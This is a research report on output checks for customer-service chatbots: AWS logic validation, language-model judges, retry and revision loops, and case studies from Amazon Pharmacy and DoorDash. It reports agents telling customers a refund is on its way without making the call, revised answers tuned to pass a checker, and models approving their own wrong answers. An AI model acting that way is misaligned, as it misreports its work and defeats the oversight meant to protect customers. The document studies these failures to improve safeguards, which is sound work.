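The most direct way to check a claimed refund is to look it up in the payment records. Checking each call cannot replace this, because it covers only the calls the agent makes. If the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way but never makes a refund call, there is no call to refuse. In Sankar and colleagues' tests with feedback, the agents failed 29.1% of tasks without executing any call that the Lean policy forbids.

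To check that a task is complete, the operator has to specify what the records should look like at the end. For a refund, that could be one payment of the right amount to the original card and a cancelled booking. A program can check the records against these conditions after the last tool call and withhold the agent's message if they don't match. It must check the records themselves, because a tool's "request accepted" response may mean only that the payment is waiting in a queue.

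Benchmarks supply the correct final state for every task, but a live service has to infer it from what the customer wrote. This is manageable for a standard refund but much harder for a request to "sort out my trip", which could have several acceptable outcomes. To check the result, the service has to translate the request into conditions that a program can test, a problem that structured calls otherwise avoid.

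A correct final state does not show that the agent followed the rules on the way. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark counted as successes.

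## What happens after an answer fails a check?

A failed check protects the customer only if some program acts on the result. LeanGuard blocks a forbidden call itself, and Microsoft's correction feature rewrites the text. AWS's logic checks only return findings, according to *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, so the company using them needs its own software to choose what the customer sees. That software also has to make sure the checks run. On two of AWS's interfaces, a request without the right tags still succeeds, and the only sign that the answer went unchecked is a counter that stays at zero.

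### Six ways to respond

Suppose the chatbot writes to the customer who flies in five days: "Yes, you can get a full refund. Cancel on the booking page before departure." The first sentence contradicts the policy. The software can respond in six ways:

| Response | What the customer sees | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | "I can't answer that" | Only the verdict | Each false alarm costs a correct answer |
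| Delete the failed part | "Cancel on the booking page before departure" | The exact words that failed | The rest may depend on what is gone |
| Replace a value | "No, you can't get a full refund", then the second sentence | The right value | A false alarm overwrites a correct value |
| Ask the user | "When does your flight leave?" | A missing fact that the customer knows | The fault may lie in the rules |
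| Retry | A new answer, after a delay | A model that can do better | A new wrong answer may pass |
| Pass to a person | A clerk's answer | Available staff | The wait and the cost |

Deleting the failed sentence does the most harm here, because the remaining sentence is accurate but a customer who follows it will cancel and lose the fare. Deletion is safer when no other sentence depends on the failed one, as with an invented price at the end of a product summary.

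Replacement works well for a claim with only two possible values. An "invalid" verdict proves the opposite of the claim, so a program can change "yes" to "no" without consulting a model. If a check proves that a refund of €89 is wrong, the right amount generally still has to come from a record or a calculation. Replacing one claim can also make the rest of the answer unsuitable. If an answer promises a refund and then explains how to cancel, few customers will want those instructions once the promise is changed to "no refund".

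Asking the user helps when the answer depends on something missing from the conversation. If the missing fact is in the booking system, looking it up is more reliable. Passing the case to a person suits questions that need judgement, but it takes staff time.

### Amazon's revision experiments

AWS recommends retrying after the two most common logical faults, which receive the verdicts "invalid" and "satisfiable". The software sends the answer back to the model with the translated premises and claims, the rules involved and the policy itself. For a "satisfiable" answer, the solver's two opposing scenarios, as in the park example, indicate the missing condition. The model rewrites the answer and the service checks it again, until the verdict is "valid" or the loop reaches a fixed limit, typically two to five rounds.

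An and colleagues tested such a loop on customer-facing policies whose formal versions people had reviewed. Approved answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. The paper describes the material in one place as a real-world policy and in another as policies from six businesses. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers to which the model added the missing conditions. The first verdict strongly affected the chance of success:

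| First verdict | What AWS recommends | Approved within five rounds | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Rewrite, then block if that fails | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | Rewrite with the missing conditions, or ask the user | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| Untranslatable | Serve without this check, or use other guardrails | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| Ambiguous | Ask the user | 24.6% | 1.71 |
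| Impossible | Ask the user, then review the policy | 0% | – |

An and colleagues do not report how many answers started in each row, so 83.3% could be as few as five out of six. The pattern still makes sense, because rewriting can repair an answer but not a policy model. In the Ryanair example, the verdict was "impossible" because two formal rules conflicted, and neither rewording the answer nor asking the passenger could have resolved that. An and colleagues found that changing the policy model also worked better than changing the answer when answers were ambiguous or untranslatable.

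The recommendation for untranslatable answers can let a revised answer leave the loop unchecked. For example, if the model replaces its promise of a refund with vague encouragement that matches none of the policy's variables, the new verdict is "untranslatable", and software that follows the table may send the text to the customer.

Success in this experiment meant passing the checker, so 46% is a rate of approval, not of correctness. A second experiment shows that the two can differ widely. An and colleagues ran up to ten rounds of revision on their benchmark of questions about policy documents, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reviser and varying which checker supplied the feedback. One alternative checker, FACTS Grounding, is a published method that prompts a language model to judge whether a document supports an answer.

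| Checker | Approved at first | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions approved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's logic checker | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Panel of three language-model judgements | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| FACTS Grounding, span version | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON version | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |

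The last column matters most because it rests on human labels. People had marked 14 questions as impossible to answer from the source, and three of the judges eventually approved an answer to every one. The count may slightly overstate the judges' errors, since it would include a revised answer that correctly said the document does not settle the question. But the revision prompt did not invite such a reply, whereas AWS's current template does, by telling the model to explain what further information it needs.

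The prompt also described every rejected answer as incorrect. About two thirds of the benchmark's original answers are correct, so the model often received instructions to fix an answer that was already right.

The logic checker's final answers are the soundest by An and colleagues' definition, which counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions and so favours a checker that approves little. The logic checker approved only 23.6% of cases. When the three-vote panel reviewed the final answers, it disagreed with the logic checker's approvals in 10.1% of all cases, which means it rejected about 43% of what the checker had approved. The corresponding shares for the three most lenient judges were 44% to 54%. The panel also makes mistakes, having approved nine of the 14 unanswerable questions, so the share of the logic checker's approvals that were actually wrong may not be 43%. Still, the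 comparison gives little evidence that any single approval from the logic checker is much more reliable than one from the lenient judges.

### Retrying until something passes

The simplest retry discards the failed answer and asks the model again from scratch. Three numbers determine its effect on a given question: e, the share of the model's drafts that are wrong; m, the share of wrong drafts that the check misses; and f, the share of correct drafts that it flags.

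Each attempt can end in three ways. With probability em, the draft is wrong and the check releases it. With probability (1 − e)(1 − f), the draft is correct and the check releases it. Otherwise, with probability r = 1 − em − (1 − e)(1 − f), the check flags the draft and the software tries again.

A wrong answer can therefore reach the customer on the first attempt with probability em, on the second with probability r × em, on the third with probability r² × em, and so on. If the attempts are independent and there is no limit, these add up to:

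em + r·em + r²·em + … = em / (1 − r) = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Take a check that misses 20% of wrong drafts and flags 10% of correct ones. On an easy question the model gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and on a hard one 90%:

| Attempts allowed | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: no answer | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 2% | 17% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
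| 2 | 94.8% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| No limit | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

On the easy question, a second attempt recovers most of the correct answers lost to false alarms and hardly changes the risk of a wrong answer. On the hard question, retrying raises that risk from 18% to 67%.

Two in three approved answers to the hard question are wrong, whether approval comes on the first attempt or the tenth. With one attempt, the customer gets no answer 73% of the time. Unlimited retries turn all those refusals into answers, most of which are wrong.

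The formula also shows that unlimited retrying is safe only when m is zero, because then no wrong answer gets through, however poor the drafts. A proof checker has an m close to zero for formal statements, as does ordinary code that tests whether a number is within its limit. But m has to count every error that matters to the customer, including wrong amounts that fall within the limit.

### Why later approvals deserve less trust

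The airline's software does not know in advance which questions are hard. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 customers ask the easy question and 100 ask the hard one:

| Attempt | Questions still open | Share of these that are hard | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Wrong share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 738 | 36 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 226 | 32% | 131 | 16 | 11% |
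| 3 | 79 | 67% | 26 | 10 | 28% |
| 4 | 43 | 90% | 7 | 7 | 50% |

Easy questions leave the loop early, so a question is more likely to be hard after each rejection. By the fourth attempt, an approved answer is as likely to be wrong as right, although neither the model nor the check has changed. With no limit on attempts, 8.8% of all customers would get a wrong answer. Using the average error rate of 18% in the formula would give only 4.7%.

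Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making enough attempts. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and used a much larger set of tests to check which were correct. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of the tasks were easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. A quarter of the wrong programs passed the standard tests. With these values, the formula above gives a limit of about 4% wrong answers on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. They concluded that some weak models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

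Those models are long out of date, but newer work confirms the mechanism. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems up to eight times and automatically checked the final answers against a reference. Three mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing the group. They judged 28% faulty when the first two attempts had included both a pass and a failure, 35% when the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. Many of the faulty solutions had the right final number but unsound reasoning, so the figures overstate how often the number itself was wrong. The airline example predicts this upward trend.

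In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves a general version of the formula and measures how much real drafts depart from independence. An older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered problems in one mathematics set correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped little because it tended to fail on the same problems.

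Asking more judges about the same draft has similar limits. In a second mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers were each approved by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers approved in that set from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, however, the majority vote cut the approval of wrong answers by a quarter. Extra judgements are therefore worthwhile only if the judges tend to approve different wrong answers.

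In the extreme case, the model writes the same wrong draft on every retry, as Spracklen and colleagues saw with many invented package names. A fixed rule will reject that draft every time, so retrying wastes effort but does no other harm. A checker that relies on language models may judge the same text differently each time, so every retry gives the wrong draft another chance to pass.

### What feedback changes

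Feedback is meant to lower e, the error rate, for the next draft. If it cut e on the hard question from 90% to 50%, 18% of the approvals on that attempt would be wrong, instead of 67%. But the model may also learn to write what the checker accepts. If m, the share of wrong answers the checker approves, also rose from 20% to 60%, then 40% of those approvals would be wrong.

Formal checkers give some of the best results because their feedback is specific and wrong answers are hard to get past them. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove claims about programs. With feedback from a proof checker, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for the model that gained most. When a proof was well formed and reached the right conclusion but contained a faulty step, models recovered in 125 of 159 cases. *LLMs as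 ASP Programmers* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 54.6% to 78.0%, when models could revise programs written in a logic language.

Weaker checkers help less reliably. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) studied models that edited the code for diagrams while a second model checked the result. Revision worked only if the checker did not approve too early and gave feedback precise enough to act on. Some revisions failed because the feedback, though correct, was vague or incomplete.

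Revision, like knowledge-based correction, can spoil a correct answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) model this in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* with two probabilities: α, that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and β, that it makes a correct answer wrong. If the current answer is correct with probability b, one more revision changes the chance of a correct answer by (1 − b)α − bβ, so revising helps only when b is below α/(α + β).

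In the invented batch of 1,000 chatbot answers from the beginning, the guardrail flagged 135 answers, of which 95 were correct, so b is about 70%. Suppose that revision fixes 60% of the wrong answers. If it spoils 10% of the correct ones, the threshold is 86%, and revising all 135 answers fixes 24 and spoils about 10. If it spoils 30%, the threshold falls to 67%, and revision still fixes 24 but spoils about 29. An operator who counts only approvals would not notice the difference between these two cases.

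Wu and colleagues measured both outcomes with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school mathematics. In a favourable setting, five rounds of revision raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. In a stress test with a deliberately unsuitable revision prompt, five rounds lowered it from 70.0% to 11.6%. The loop in both tests revised every answer five times regardless of the checker's verdict, which a sensible guardrail would not do. Stopping as soon as most of the checker's votes were favourable kept stress-test accuracy at 69.0%, which avoided nearly all the damage but did not improve on the unrevised answers. Their own stopping rule, which uses estimates of α and β, reached 72.2%, not reliably better than making no revisions.

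A model's judgment of its own answers is a particularly poor guide to revising them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images, judge their own answers and revise them over five turns. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model, while only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of the other models. Larger models may do better, but the result illustrates why feedback should come from rules or data that the answering model does not control.

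### When to stop

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with the benefit of a correct one. If a refusal scores 0, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer loses c, the next attempt is worth making only if the probability that it releases a correct answer is more than c times the probability that it releases a wrong one.

In the airline example, that ratio is about 20 on the first attempt, 8 on the second, 2.6 on the third and 1 on the fourth. If a false promise of a refund does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the software should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the software should stop after one, and at 25 times, the chatbot should not answer such questions at all. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests, even though they treated computing as free. When a wrong answer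 did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models they plotted. When the relative harm was high enough, the best limit was zero.

Refusal often has some value, especially if a clerk then answers the question. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a general rule for a model that can give up partway through its reasoning, which is to abstain once the expected value of continuing falls below the value of refusing. Suppose passing a question to a clerk is worth half as much as a correct automatic answer. With c at four, an attempt must then release at least nine correct answers for each wrong one, because approving an answer means giving up the clerk's help. The second attempt, with its ratio of 8, is therefore no longer worth making.

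Refusing too early can also block correct answers. Iyengar examined software agents that had one chance to fix a bug, with a language model deciding whether to submit the fix. The filter cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% because it withheld correct fixes and the agents had no second attempt. This measure doesn't include the benefit of withholding wrong fixes, but the drop shows why a single retry is often worthwhile when false alarms are common.

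Time also limits the number of attempts. An and colleagues report an average of 5 to 15 seconds for each logic check, so an answer that goes through five revisions needs 30 to 90 seconds for the checks alone. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the company charges for every check whatever the verdict, and the service can check only complete answers, so the customer cannot start reading until the checks finish.

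For the refund chatbot, a reasonable policy is to allow one or two revisions after an "invalid" or "satisfiable" verdict, where the feedback identifies a rule or a missing condition. After an "impossible" verdict, a person should review the rules. If the verdict is ambiguous because of the customer's wording, the chatbot should ask the customer to clarify. Once the chatbot reaches the revision limit, AWS's guidance allows it to send either a standard message or the "best response with a warning". The second option gives the customer an answer that has failed every check, so a refusal is better for a question about money.

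## How many wrong answers do the checks catch?

The retry calculations used a hypothetical check that misses 20% of wrong answers. The most detailed counts for a real logic validator come from An and colleagues, who tested Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks on answers without revising them.

### Amazon's benchmark

An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents in which an answer often holds only under certain conditions. Their version has 563 question-answer pairs, 377 correct and 186 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 112 contradict the document, 56 leave out a necessary condition, four combine contradictory conditions, and 14 respond to the unanswerable questions from the revision experiments. Each checker judged every pair three times, making 1,689 decisions, 558 on wrong answers and 1,131 on correct ones. Amazon's software had translated the documents into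 policy models, which no person had reviewed.

At the strictest setting, where all three translations of an answer must agree, the service approved 10 of the 558 wrong answers (1.8%) and 169 of the 1,131 correct ones (14.9%). It therefore stopped 98% of the wrong answers, but also 85% of the correct ones. Other checkers struck the balance differently:

| Checker | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Wrong share of approvals |
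|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Amazon, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 | 98.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35 | 400 | 97.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| MiniCheck | 195 | 954 | 88.5% | 17.0% |

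LINC and Logic-LM also translate text into logic, but they translate the rules again for every question. MiniCheck compares the claims in an answer with the document, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether several answers from a model agree. LINC had the fewest wrong approvals partly because it often gave no verdict. It failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 1,149 for Logic-LM and five for Amazon's checker.

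The comparison with the thinking judge matters most to an operator choosing a product. Amazon's checker let through about a fifth as many wrong answers as the judge, but the judge approved nearly four times as many correct ones. The judge's approvals were almost as reliable, with 7.3% wrong against 5.6% for Amazon's. That difference is too small to establish with this data. Each pair went through three times, so as few as four wrong answers could account for all ten of Amazon's wrong approvals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so a current judge or translator would probably do better.

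### What "99%" means

An and colleagues' main claim is that the service exceeds 99% soundness. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the checker approved a wrong answer:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

But a checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because only a third of the answers are wrong. A checker that approved only 30 answers, picked at random, would let through about ten wrong ones and also score 99.4%.

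Someone reading an approved answer needs a different figure. The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or 5.6%.

An and colleagues considered using precision, the share of approvals that are right (94.4%), but chose soundness because of customer feedback. Their customers run chatbots that hold thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. A rejected answer can be revised or passed to a member of staff, but a wrong promise about an interest rate does harm. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards a checker for abstaining, and also report approval recall (14.9%).

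This is a reasonable way to plan for the total number of bad approvals. It fits less well with the aim in the paper's introduction, that service staff can rely on an answer the guardrail marks as valid, because that depends on precision.

Both measures also depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of cases instead of a third, and the checkers perform as they did on the benchmark. Out of 1,000 answers, Amazon's checker would approve about one wrong answer and 142 correct ones, so 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. The thinking judge would approve about four wrong answers and 522 correct ones, so 0.8% of its approvals would be wrong. Soundness would also rise, but so would the soundness of a checker that approves everything, which would reach 99% with a chatbot that errs in 1% of cases. The miss rate of 1.8% applies better to other chatbots because it depends only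 on the kind of wrong answers they give, not on how many.

Amazon's public wording is harder to defend. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Most readers would take this to mean that the service recognises up to 99 of every 100 correct answers. On the benchmark it recognised 15 of every 100. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, lower than the 67% it would have scored by approving every answer. The announcement names no test and came out three months before the first version of the paper, so the 99% figure may rest on other data. In the published results, though, recognising correct answers is what the service does worst, and its strength is refusing to approve wrong ones.

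### Altered answers and real mistakes

An and colleagues made 172 of the 186 wrong answers by altering correct ones, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each of those. They deleted a condition, changed a "yes" to a "no", or merged two incompatible sets of conditions. They concede that the altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make, and they leave a test on real mistakes to future work.

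The bias could go either way. A reversed "yes" is a flat contradiction, which a solver is well suited to catch. A chatbot's own mistake may depend on something the policy model has no variable for, like the fake doctor's note, and so pass the check. But some real mistakes are cruder than a missing condition and may be easier to catch.

Detection can be much less reliable than the results at the top of the table above. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for a consumer-complaints chatbot that runs on a small model, and it reached an F1 score of 69 out of 100. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, the best method scored 0.688 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Neither project tested a solver, so these scores do not give a miss rate for Amazon's service.

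An and colleagues' Ryanair case study comes closer to realistic conditions. Its 62 test items included statements from the refund policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and others written by three people. Eighteen were wrong. With an unreviewed policy model, the service approved two of the 18 wrong items and 11 of the 44 correct ones. After several hours of human review, it approved none of the wrong items and 20 of the correct ones. So reviewing the rules may both catch more wrong answers and approve more correct ones, which no change of threshold can do. But with only 18 wrong items, a check that misses one wrong answer in ten would still catch them all about 15% of the time. Also, only about a third of the test items were new to the people who had revised the rules.

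### What is left after the other safeguards

On a single attempt, as in the retry calculations, the share of answers still wrong with every guardrail switched on is em, the error rate e times the miss rate m. With e at 5% and m at 20%, that share is 1%.

The multiplication is correct only if m describes the errors that actually reach the check. Training, retrieval and good prompts remove some errors first, and they tend to remove the easy ones. Take 1,000 invented answers, and divide the wrong ones into plain errors, which the check misses 10% of the time, and subtle errors, which it misses half the time:

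| | Plain errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without other safeguards | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Missed by the check | 15 | 25 | 40 (20%) |
| Wrong answers after other safeguards | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Missed by the check | 1 | 20 | 21 (42%) |

A developer who tested the check on the first 200 errors would report a miss rate of 20% and expect 1% of answers to be undetected errors. The true figure is 2.1%, even though the check catches the same share of each kind of error as before.

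A check catches fewer errors when it relies on the same faulty source as the model. Suppose 30 of the 50 remaining errors come from an outdated policy that both use, so the check misses all 30. If it catches 80% of the other 20, then 34 wrong answers get through, or 3.4%.

The miss rate can also fall. If retrieval corrects outdated facts and leaves mainly arithmetic errors, a check that redoes the arithmetic will catch nearly all the remaining errors. The operator has to find out which errors remain, and the mix varies a great deal. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' errors into factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning accounted for 89% of 3,499 errors on a set of general instructions and 98% of 1,985 errors on mathematics problems. A perfect factual filter would have removed 11% of the errors on general instructions and at most 2% of those on mathematics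 problems.

### Experiments that add or remove a layer

Researchers can avoid this guesswork by running the same questions with and without the check, but few have done so. Some experiments that seem to test a guardrail layer actually test something else.

In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) of AWS had an agent answer questions about the financial filings of four companies. They used Amazon's translation software to write more than 80 rules, for example that return on assets equals net income divided by average total assets. With the rules, factual correctness rose from 90.4% to 94.7%. But the rules went into the agent's prompt, and no solver checked the answers afterwards. In this report's terms, the rules are a generation-time safeguard, so the 4.3-point gain is not evidence that checking output works.

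This is weak evidence even for putting rules in prompts. A language model graded the answers, and the paper does not give the number of questions. The success rates for six search methods, such as 0.048, 0.143 and 0.619, are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests a test of 21 questions. If so, the gain is about one question. The much larger jump, from 52.4% to 90.4%, came when the researchers gave the model a calculator, a Python program and web search.

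An and colleagues similarly gave formal rules, as text, to a panel of three language-model judgements that checked answers, in a run with 1,566 decisions. With only the source document, the panel approved 26 wrong answers and 304 correct ones. With only the rules, it approved 18 wrong and 259 correct, and with both, 37 wrong and 358 correct. The rules mainly changed how readily the panel approved answers, whether wrong or correct.

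Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) tested checks on finished text in *Grounded Optimization*. Their system rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement. Models tend to add skills the applicant never had when doing this. In one example, the model added Microsoft's cloud services to a job that had involved only Amazon's. Without safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano made 62 detected errors when rewriting 25 fictional résumés. Strict instructions in the prompt reduced this to zero, leaving the output checks nothing to catch. With all five layers of the system in place, there were three detected errors, two of which were probably mistakes by the scoring program.

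That result holds for one model at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Indukuri and Agrawal argue that output checks matter more at higher temperatures and with weaker models. This is plausible, but in those conditions they tested only two versions, one with no safeguards and one with all five layers. At temperature 1, for instance, detected errors fell from 45 to 6, but we can't tell how far they would have fallen with the prompt alone. The check for foreign cloud services also shares its code with the program that scores the results. It reverses whatever it detects before scoring, so a score of zero errors is guaranteed.

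*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better experiment, on an agent that builds playlists for NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming platform. A user who types "Africa" may want the song by Toto, but a language model tends to interpret the word as the continent. The agent therefore checks the model's interpretation against the live catalogue before any search tool uses it. This check happens earlier than a guardrail on a finished answer, but it also compares a model's output with trusted data.

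The researchers removed the parts of the check one at a time and replayed the same requests three times:

| Safeguards in place | Requests with a misidentified song or artist |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% |
| Lookup, and instructions on how to weigh the results | 10.8% |
| Lookup, instructions and fixed rules that block doubtful plans | 9.6% |

All the safeguards together cut misidentification by a little under half and added more than four seconds to a typical request. The last reduction, from 10.8% to 9.6%, is within the variation between runs. The requests came from a collection of 298 that the team had deliberately filled with ambiguous names and other hard cases, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. Most failures without the safeguards were empty results, not confident mistakes, so part of the improvement comes from returning a result where there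 had been none rather than from suppressing hallucinations.

NetEase also ran a randomized trial with about a million users, comparing people who had the playlist product with people who did not. A measure of playlist retention rose by more than two percentage points. Everyone who had the product also had the check, so the trial did not measure the check's effect.

### Amazon Pharmacy

MEDIC, which drafts patients' directions for taking a medicine, has been tested in both a controlled comparison and a live trial. According to Stanford University (2025), the team from Amazon and Stanford added guardrails after finding that standard language models made more errors than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used. MEDIC stops when a draft conflicts with the medication catalogue, contains two values for one component, has a dose without a verb, lacks a frequency, or mentions a tablet or capsule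 without a dose. A technician then writes the directions unaided.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* compares MEDIC with a rival model trained on 1.5 million past directions. Reviewers examined both systems' drafts for the same 1,200 prescriptions and counted errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back. The rival made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions for which MEDIC produced a draft. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it withheld drafts for the other prescriptions.

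These ratios give a rough estimate of how many errors the rules catch. For every 100 errors by MEDIC, the rival made 151, of which 58 were on prescriptions that MEDIC's rules allowed and 93 on those they stopped. Applying the same rules to the rival would therefore have removed about 60% of its errors. It would also have withheld about 20% of its drafts. Amazon rounded that share to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so it could be anything from 10% to 30%. The margins of error on both ratios are wide, and the count leaves out any mistakes technicians make on the withheld prescriptions. Even so, this is good evidence that simple yes-or-no rules can identify the cases where a model is most likely to be wrong. Both models are small and old by now, and a current one would make fewer errors for the rules to catch.

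In live use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33%, with a margin of error from 26% to 40%. A near-miss is an error that a pharmacist catches before the medicine reaches the patient. A 2025 abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes this as a 33% reduction in "medication direction errors", which is a broader claim than the study supports.

The 33% comes from comparing the pharmacy before and after MEDIC replaced an older system. New drafts, new guardrails and a tool that flags technicians' typing errors were introduced at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the guardrails contributed. Anything else that changed in the pharmacy during that time would also affect the figure, and the researchers acknowledge the limits of such comparisons.

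In an earlier test, the flagging tool caught 95.1% of 795 past errors. The test included only errors, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The researchers report that live performance differed from the test but give no live figure.

### DoorDash

DoorDash, a delivery company, put a guardrail on the chatbot that helps its couriers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, first tried a more sophisticated checker, but it was too slow and expensive, so they adopted one with two stages. First, a cheap program measures how closely an answer's wording resembles the company's help articles. If the resemblance is too weak, a language model reads the answer, the articles and the conversation, and judges whether the articles support the answer. When an answer fails, the system can try again or hand the courier to a human agent.

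Only answers that fail the first stage reach the second, which saves money but lets some wrong answers skip the second check. An answer that copies a help article but changes "24 hours" to "48 hours" is still very similar to the article, so it may reach the courier after the first stage alone. If the first stage passes a share a of the wrong answers, and the second passes a share b of the rest, the guardrail misses a + (1 − a)b of them. With both at 10%, it misses 19%. The total can't fall below a, however good the second stage's language model is.

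Jia and colleagues write that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%. If the 90% figure is right, the similarity program cleared at most a tenth of the wrong answers, which would be impressive for such a simple test. But that figure is the company's own claim about its product, and they do not report the error rate before or after, the number of conversations, or who decided what counted as a hallucination. DoorDash could have measured the effect by switching the guardrail on for a random half of conversations and having people grade a sample from each half.

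Sixteen months later, DoorDash reported another 90% reduction in hallucinations, this time from changing what the model reads. In *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that the support chatbot struggled with raw logs, misread fields and suggested policies that did not exist. They condensed the logs into a short structured summary and measured the reduction in simulated conversations, with one language model playing the customer and another grading the replies. They write that the result carried over to live traffic but do not give the live figures.

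Together, the two results would leave 1% of the original hallucinations only if the guardrail caught 90% of the errors that remain with the cleaner input. DoorDash measured its guardrail before that change, on a chatbot with different faults, so the 90% rate may not hold.

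## Which errors pass the checks?

Some wrong answers pass the checks because no rule covers them, and others because a rule, a record or a translation is wrong. A stricter threshold helps with few of these errors, and an operator can't tell from the miss rate which problem to fix.

### Claims the rules cannot express

A logic validator tests only what its variables can express, which is why the fake doctor's note could pass. The airline's rules have the same gap. If a customer writes that they bought the ticket last night with a neighbour's card without permission, the solver can still prove that a refund is due, because neither refund condition covers who owns the card.

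Such gaps can matter more than faulty logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates written requirements into temporal logic. The system correctly translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences in two carefully filtered test sets, but on driving law its main limitation was missing vocabulary. An and colleagues say that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions in a policy are hard to formalize without human review.

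Amazon's service lists relevant text that it could not translate, but AWS's documented ranking of verdicts from worst to best does not include "untranslatable". So an answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim can apparently count as valid overall.

### What the answer leaves out

A "satisfiable" verdict catches a promise that omits one of its conditions, but an omission can also leave every remaining claim true. Suppose the customer who flies in five days asks whether to cancel now, and the chatbot replies that they can cancel on the booking page at any time before departure. This follows from the policy, so the verdict is "valid", but the customer will lose the fare.

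An answer marked "valid" can still omit a consequence the customer needs to know, because the validator checks only whether the stated claims follow from the rules. The airline can add a rule that any answer about cancelling must state whether a refund is due, but such rules catch only omissions that someone has foreseen.

### Mistranslations that the models share

Amazon's system approved 27 of 558 wrong answers when it used one translation, and 10 when it required three translations to agree. If each translator had failed independently at the single-translation rate, the system would have approved about one in 9,000 wrong answers instead of one in 56. Shared mistranslations could explain the difference, but so could faults in the unreviewed policy models that all three translators used.

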